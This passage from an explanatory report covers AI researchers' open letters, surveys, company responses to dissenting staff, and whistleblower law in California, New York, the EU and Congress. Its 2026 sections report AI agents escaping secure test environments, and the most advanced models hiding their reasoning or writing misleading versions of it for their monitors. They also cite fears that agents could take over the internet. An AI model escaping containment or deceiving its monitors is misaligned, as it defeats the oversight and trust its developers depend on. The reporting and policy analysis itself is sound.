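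Later that June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published a statement condemning Kilcher's actions, and more than 300 people signed it. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to detect it, but said that Kilcher had shown none that justified releasing the bots. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher in Australia, pointed out that no university ethics board would have approved an experiment on people without their knowledge.

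Kilcher called the project a prank and asked his critics to name someone he had harmed. The board's users were already reading the same kind of abuse from one another, so the project may well have done little extra harm. But that does not answer Oakden-Rayner's objection about consent. Liang and Reich's statement came too late to affect the release, and they were mainly trying to establish a norm for the next one.

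### Three public statements

A few hundred researchers could agree about one man's bots, but agreeing on the direction of the whole field was much harder. In three well-known statements, researchers called for very different things.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
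| Demand | All laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; governments should impose a halt if they refuse | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| When the halt would end | After at least six months, used to write shared safety rules | No halt | When there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" |
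| Signers | More than 30,000, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | More than 350 at first, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | More than 100,000, including Bengio, Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry |
| What followed | No major laboratory announced a pause | Political leaders began to discuss the risk openly | The leading companies continued |

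Hinton and Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI, so it was hard to dismiss them as uninformed. Their signatures did not stop the companies from developing AI. Musk started his own AI company the year he signed the pause letter. That April, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail and that his company was not yet training GPT-5, the letter's obvious target.

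The extinction statement probably had the most influence, though it asked for the least. It was one sentence long, and company heads could sign it without changing their plans. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament that September. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November, though others had also been pressing for one. The July 2026 statement by AI company employees also avoided asking the companies to stop on their own.

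### The case against the statements

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to the pause letter within days. The letter cited their work on the dangers of large language models, but they thought the letter distracted people from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they built their systems.

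The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested part of this objection in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments are good evidence about readers, but they could not show whether legislators, who have limited time, neglect one danger when they attend to another.

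Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's main AI research team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected on different grounds, fearing that frightened governments would write rules only the largest companies could afford to follow. The extinction statement was open to this objection because the heads of those companies had signed it. The objection fits the 2025 statement less well, since none of them signed that call to prohibit what they were trying to build. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought a prohibition would instead concentrate power in governments. He argued that scientists could hardly agree that superintelligence was safe without studying one, so governments would end up building it themselves and have a monopoly.

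Parnas had raised much the same problem about testing. People can't have much confidence in a system they can't test under realistic conditions, so a requirement for confidence may never be met. Supporters of the prohibition can accept this, since they would say that a system too dangerous to test is also too dangerous to build. Opponents can argue, as Lipton did, that developers should learn from smaller systems as they go, but this works only if larger systems fail in similar ways.

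LeCun and others also called the danger speculative, because nobody had built a machine that could escape human control or knew how to. Like Leo Szilard in 1939, the signers could not point to a past disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought six months was far too little and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

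### How divided are AI researchers?

Open letters show how many people agree with a statement but not how many disagree. In late 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at about 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

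Survey respondents were almost evenly split on the speed of progress. About 35% thought slower progress would be better for humanity, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% liked the current pace. Only about 15% of the people contacted responded, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey with questions closer to the superintelligence statement. About 70% of respondents opposed halting research on human-level AI until there was a way to control it fully. But 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing human-level AI directly. Many AI researchers therefore seem to share some of the signers' worries without supporting their remedy, much as most physicists in 1986 opposed SDI but not laboratory research on missile defense. Both AI surveys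 came before the rapid advances of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the argument that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who worried least tended to know the least about such ideas. In the 1986 poll of physicists, opposition to SDI was likewise highest among those who said they knew the most about it. Knowledge may have caused the concern in both cases, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger.

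## How have AI companies treated dissent among their own staff?

Unlike researchers who said in those surveys that AI was moving too fast, employees who say so to their own company risk losing their jobs or a fortune in shares. Yet in September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies announced that they also thought AI should slow down.

### Google and OpenAI before 2026

In the spring of 2018, Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under a program called Project Maven. Several thousand signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google should not be "in the business of war," and about a dozen resigned. Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review. In June it gave in, said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. AI engineers were scarce, which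 must have helped the protesters. But Palantir, a defense contractor, took over work on Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped the rule against weapons from its principles.

In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work. Gebru objected alone at first. She asked who had reviewed the paper and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also criticized the company's treatment of women on an internal email list. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says she had not resigned and Google fired her. More than 2,000 colleagues protested. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologized for the distrust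 the affair had caused, and Google promised to change how it reviewed sensitive research, but Gebru did not return. A few months later Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

At OpenAI in November 2023, the objectors had the power to dismiss the chief executive. The board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was one of the four directors behind the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

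A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded that the board had not acted over product safety or the pace of development, although many people saw the dispute as a fight about safety. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The staff's threat to leave was very effective, but they used it against the only people inside the company who could overrule its chief executive. The staff also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been about to let them sell some of their shares.

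In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." That month Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never used that power.

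In June 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money that employees have earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
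- to let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand. It said it agreed that debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline, which met part of the second demand. The fourth demand is the hardest for any company to accept, because it lets employees judge when the other channels have failed, and some of what they know could help a thief or a rival. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, so they were evidently not reassured about retaliation.

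### The July statement

Two years later, signing a statement looked much safer. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 appeal to the American government. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, also signed, so junior employees could sign without contradicting their superiors. Jasmine Wang, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, had coined the term "pacing."

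Some signers' personal comments were much blunter than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" toward a point where AI improves itself like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The statement contained no demands on the companies, so they had nothing to refuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said that week he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down. By early September Pachocki had gone further than the statement. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at top speed for much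 longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

Other people wanted AI to develop faster. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks they expect less from it, and that what they call fast is very fast by historical standards but much slower than what the signers fear. He concedes that there are reasons to worry about any group with the power to steer the technology. Most of OpenAI's several thousand employees did not sign, though it's impossible to tell how many of them disagreed.

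### Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and explained why in seven posts on X. According to Stanciuc's summary, he argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, and that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work, but he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

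Coxon gave up his shares, which makes it hard to believe that his warning was meant to advertise a frighteningly powerful product, though it doesn't make him right about the danger. Such warnings usually raise that suspicion, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon denied his was a "marketing stunt."

Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, head of alignment science Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Hubinger's figure is a personal guess, and AI researchers are generally less pessimistic. His remark about the plan is better evidence because his job requires him to know whether Anthropic has one.

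Anthropic did not immediately comment, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon did. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The post notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building, and concludes that he and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

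### The chief executives call for a slowdown

Amodei (2026) published his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the summer's security incidents had persuaded him that a more capable group of AI agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

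Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, like an employee's, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei stressed that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

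He also said a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those problems. Now they could, and he thought another year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to people who accuse him of inconsistency, but Coxon could still ask why Anthropic had helped use up so much time if time is so valuable.

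According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right," as Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*. Altman also matched Amodei's pledge about outside evaluators, but Musk's statement contained no commitment that anyone could check.

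In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can benefit the leading company, but that company can also lose its lead if others don't slow down as much, so the commercial motive is less clear than it may seem.

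Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, because customers then get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Since the companies say that none of them can slow down alone, the plaintiffs are challenging the only voluntary remedy the companies consider workable.

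Praising a rival's essay may not amount to an agreement, and Amodei had seen the legal problem and asked the government to enable talks between the companies. But the suit also cites the July statement as an early stage of the alleged scheme, so an employee who signs the next statement may be creating evidence against the company. This gives the company's lawyers a new reason to discourage signing. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 did not face this risk because they had no paying customers to sue them.

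On September 26, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure testing environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. OpenAI was willing to stop work, at least after an accident, but its staff had been less successful when they warned of a problem in advance.

### The warning emails

Months before OpenAI's models first broke out, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) bases this on messages its reporters saw. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

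These employees raised their concerns the way companies usually ask, by writing privately about a specific fault to people with the power to fix it. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards, so at least part of the remedy was feasible.

Better monitoring might not have prevented the escapes, though. Executives at a large company also receive many warnings about problems that never occur, and reporters rarely see those warnings. This is partly why Roger Boisjoly's memo about the space shuttle's seals looks prophetic. Still, the executives seem to have answered a question about safety with a point about the schedule, which would have been a poor answer even if nothing had gone wrong.

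### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Two days after the *Times* story, the public learned that OpenAI had fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

All three had worked closely on safety, and two of them regularly dealt with outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had asked to investigate after one of the summer's incidents. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another program can check it for signs of cheating, but some newer training methods and designs make such checks harder. On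 September 1 the news site The Information had reported security concerns about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and some colleagues apparently suspected the three of leaking the story.

On October 8, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that answered the accusations they had heard. OpenAI responded the next day. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) give the company's side.

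| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for dismissal | A "thorough investigation" found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information; it told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct | They stayed within their jobs and the company's norms at the time | Which policies, and whether OpenAI had written them by then |
| Motive | Not "safety concerns or speaking out" | Balesni: they had put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | What the people who made the decision were thinking |
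| Korbak's contact with METR | Did not link the dismissals to METR | Korbak: OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that this was the reason | What he told METR that he should not have |
| Balesni's work with other companies | Gave no specifics | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and understood that senior people supported the work | Whether anyone approved the particular documents |
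| Wang's access to an executive's email | Gave no specifics | She had it for recruiting and asked the IT staff to end it; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | Whether the company's records agree |
| The leak about Astra | Gave no specifics | They deny it and say the article undermined their own work | Who leaked the story |
| A memo at board level | Gave no specifics | They have heard rumors, but nobody at OpenAI asked them about it | Whether it played any part |

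Only the researchers have given details, so this comparison favors them. OpenAI may have good reasons to say little, such as the privacy of former employees or the risk of a lawsuit. The letter also says only that Korbak "made every effort" to act within OpenAI's policies while the company was still developing some of them, which is weaker than saying that he broke none.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Robert Oppenheimer's opponents cited real lapses against him in 1954, after he had opposed them over the hydrogen bomb.

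A closer precedent is Google's case against Mitchell in 2021, which was about confidential files. Another is from 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had complained to its board about weak security, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, as colleagues often did, and OpenAI said that his complaints had nothing to do with the firing. Wang may have had him in mind when she wrote that the three "were not the first." Nobody outside these companies knows how many employees shared similar material and kept their jobs, so outsiders can't tell whether the critics were treated more harshly.

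Safety researchers are unusually exposed to this kind of accusation because a company that invites outside evaluators needs someone to give them information, and the quality of their work depends on what they are told. The letter asks OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Whichever side is right, OpenAI could enforce a clear rule without looking vindictive, and employees could follow it without asking a lawyer before each conversation.

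The letter also asks OpenAI to keep its September promise about embedded evaluators, and asks both OpenAI and its rivals not to make models any harder to monitor while the companies depend on monitoring for safety. Its authors worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see.

### The models that stay inside

In November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI talked to a reporter anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said unreleased models had become so powerful, and so hard to contain in tests, that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring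 them. One researcher said models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully," and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

Some of the sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only what they produce, for example in science or mathematics. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared they would choose profit over safety.

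The phrase "many employees" doesn't show how common the concern was, because it gives no figure and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than others do. But the companies did not deny that the models were hard to control. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even when doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson also made a good objection to the third proposal, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Doing so keeps the model away from criminals, but it does little about a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's had. Fewer outsiders would also be able to notice a problem.

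Amodei is among those who think the problem can be solved. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He wrote that authoritarian states must not build it first and that the benefits are too great to give up. He argued that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully people build AI, and so are not fixed like those of a dice roll. He added that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build it safely. He did not say in that passage what would convince him, and an employee who already believes this has no way to hold him to the promise.

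A few influential people think the danger is overstated. Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that worries about an existential threat were "complete B.S." In 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Nvidia profits from faster AI development, while LeCun had long argued that language models were the wrong route to human-level intelligence. The rapid progress of 2026 counts against LeCun's view of what such models can do, but it does not show that they will become uncontrollable.

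### What changes when the boss agrees?

Objectors have less to fear from saying that AI is dangerous when their leaders say so too. Hubinger could say that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, since Amodei had been saying similar things for years. Leaders can also act on an objection, as they did in 2018 in response to Maven's critics. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei was also proposing laws that would require such evaluators and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

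He has even tried to use employees' freedom to leave. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This fits Albert Hirschman's point that managers listen more closely to people who might go elsewhere. The approach works less well for someone like Coxon, who thought both companies were behaving irresponsibly and left the industry.

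Leaders can also weaken an objection by agreeing with it. Hirschman described how President Johnson's government let officials who doubted the Vietnam War speak freely in meetings, where colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance. The doubters felt they had done their duty and everyone else felt they had listened, but the war continued. Something similar could happen in a company where all the staff accept that AI might kill everyone but keep training the next model.

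General agreement about the danger also does little to protect employees who raise specific objections. The two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring asked for something that might have delayed a release. On September 12, Altman promised outside evaluators broad access. By October 1, OpenAI had dismissed the employee who was its technical contact with METR, for reasons it has not made public.

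The unpopular opinion inside AI companies may now be that they should go faster. An employee at Anthropic or OpenAI who believes that the models are safe enough, and that patients waiting for new medicines will die because of delay, now disagrees with the chief executive as well as with many colleagues. Amodei takes such deaths seriously and wrote that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. But none of the open letters from AI companies' staff in 2024 or 2026 was about going faster, and managers who want honest advice should check that employees who favor going faster aren't keeping quiet.

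## What protects an AI researcher who objects?

Most American employers can dismiss someone for almost any reason unless a law forbids it. An AI researcher who calls a project too dangerous therefore depends on whistleblower laws. Most of those laws protect only people who report illegal acts, and training a model that might escape its developer's control is usually legal.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an incident from the summer in which an OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken a law, but no equivalent federal law covers private companies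 in general. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of publicly traded companies, but only if they report something like securities fraud. A researcher with a safety concern would have to argue that executives had misled investors about the danger.

### California's SB 53

California went further in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk," even if the company has broken no law. The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model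 must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents," such as a harmful theft of a model or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief directors every quarter.

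An employee who sues must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) complains that the law doesn't spell out back pay or damages and still permits forced arbitration. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* is more optimistic about damages, but says the state's maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000, is too little to deter a large AI company.

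SB 53 also expanded what the rest of the staff can safely report. California already protected any employee, whatever their job, who reports a suspected violation of the law, and that protection now covers reports that an AI company has breached its duties under SB 53. Large AI companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all AI companies must report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

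### The September amendments

Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer. Legislators narrowed the protection between September 2 and 5, 2025, days before the final votes. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the change excluded thousands of staff, as well as contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering all of them.

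Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall many details of the changes. His spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower version. He said that if too many people had these protections, more people would use them unfairly against companies, and that companies had a legitimate concern about their trade secrets.

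Supporters also had reason to worry that the whole bill would fail. The governor had vetoed Wiener's broader AI bill a year earlier. A California State Assembly analysis lists several business groups that opposed SB 53 or wanted it amended, though Anthropic supported it.

The critics are right that the amendments excluded most of the people originally covered, at least for dangers that break no law. But the employees who are still covered don't have to wait until someone is hurt, as the newspaper suggested they mostly would. They may report a foreseeable danger if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. The incidents involving injury help define which employees' jobs qualify. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a court might read "responsible for" broadly enough to include anyone working on information security. Nobody will know until an employee has sued, so that possibility offers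 little reassurance to someone deciding whether to speak.

Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is also weaker than it looks. A contractor's report would go to the same officials as a safety manager's, and California exempts such reports from its public records law. Covering more people would probably produce more mistaken or malicious complaints, but it would not disclose trade secrets to any new recipients.

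### New York and Europe

New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It protects employees and contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. They must usually try to tell the employer before going to the authorities. When New York passed its own AI safety law in December 2025, legislators left this protection in place instead of copying California's.

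The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and relatives who might suffer for someone's report. People can report internally or go straight to a public authority. They can also go public if the authority doesn't act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Since August 2026 these rules have applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool.

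The directive still protects only people who report a suspected breach of the law, or at least an act that defeats the law's purpose. This requirement is less restrictive than it would be in America, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," including those that arise during development. A researcher who thinks a company is neglecting a serious danger can therefore often describe that neglect as a breach. But most frontier research happens in the United States, and an engineer employed under California law probably couldn't use the European rules to challenge a dismissal.

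### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). One of them, Chris Coons, worried that technology companies know much more about the dangers of their products than regulators or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a superior. It would also protect reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, and of any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about OpenAI's weak security might have qualified. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if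 the department hadn't decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the case into arbitration.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to delete the words about a failure to respond. Otherwise, a company could point to even a superficial response and argue that the employee had nothing to report. They also want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can prove otherwise. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. A presumption would make the company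 produce its evidence, though it would not settle who is right.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither version of the whistleblower protections had become law by the start of December. Broader AI bills have also moved slowly. As of September, none of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

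Congress could also weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Depending on the final wording, the override could cover SB 53's whistleblower rules.

### What nuclear workers have

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists a 1978 law for nuclear workers among the bill's precedents. The law, now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, protects people who work for nuclear plants or their contractors when they report a suspected violation of nuclear safety law to their employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, refuse to take part in one, or testify before Congress. Someone punished for doing so has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can go to court if the department takes more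 than a year to decide. The burden of proof is essentially the same as in SB 53 and the federal AI bill.

The AI bill is more generous on paper, since it offers double back pay and covers warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. Nuclear workers need that second protection less because the NRC's detailed safety rules cover every reactor, so a serious danger will usually involve breaking one of them. The NRC also keeps inspectors at the plants and can fine an owner who retaliates or order a reactor to shut down.

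Even so, objections can take a long time to get results. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer for the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, found that one reactor's crew was routinely moving all its hot fuel into a storage pool at once, which the plant's license did not allow. He argued with his managers for many months before going to the NRC, where some officials had known about the practice for years. After *Time* put him on its cover in 1996, the NRC tightened its supervision of the plant and barred its reactors from restarting without the commissioners' approval. Galatis eventually left the industry.

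He could at least point to a rule that somebody else had written. An AI researcher in California can point to the company's safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding, but the company wrote the framework and can change it as long as it publishes a reason within 30 days.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its non-disparagement terms. The policy affirms employees' right to report to government agencies and through the company's anonymous hotline. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic promised in its 2024 safety policy that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

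These promises go beyond SB 53 by protecting public criticism. But employees still owe their company confidentiality. They can say that it is racing ahead recklessly, as Jacob Coxon did, but generally can't publish the test results that would show whether they are right.

Companies have good reasons for secrecy. A published training method could help a rival that takes fewer precautions, and details of a security flaw could help a thief steal the model. Federal trade secret law lets people disclose secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law, so it does little for an employee worried about a lawful project. Companies would lose little secrecy if that exception also covered serious dangers. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosures when other channels have failed, as AI company staff requested in their 2024 open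 letter, or when the danger is imminent. That is harder to justify for technical details, which can't be made secret again.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so neither would clearly have protected Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR. The evaluators' own staff are also exposed, because they may see a company misreport its test results but don't work for that company. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to protect anyone who has access to an unreleased model under a written agreement.

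### An engineer and a lawful training run

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco helps train models at a large AI company. She thinks the next model could escape the company's control and kill many people. The company has followed its framework and told the authorities everything it must, so no American law forbids the training run.

| Rules | Whom she could tell | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | A superior or a government agency | None, unless she reasonably believes the company is breaking a law |
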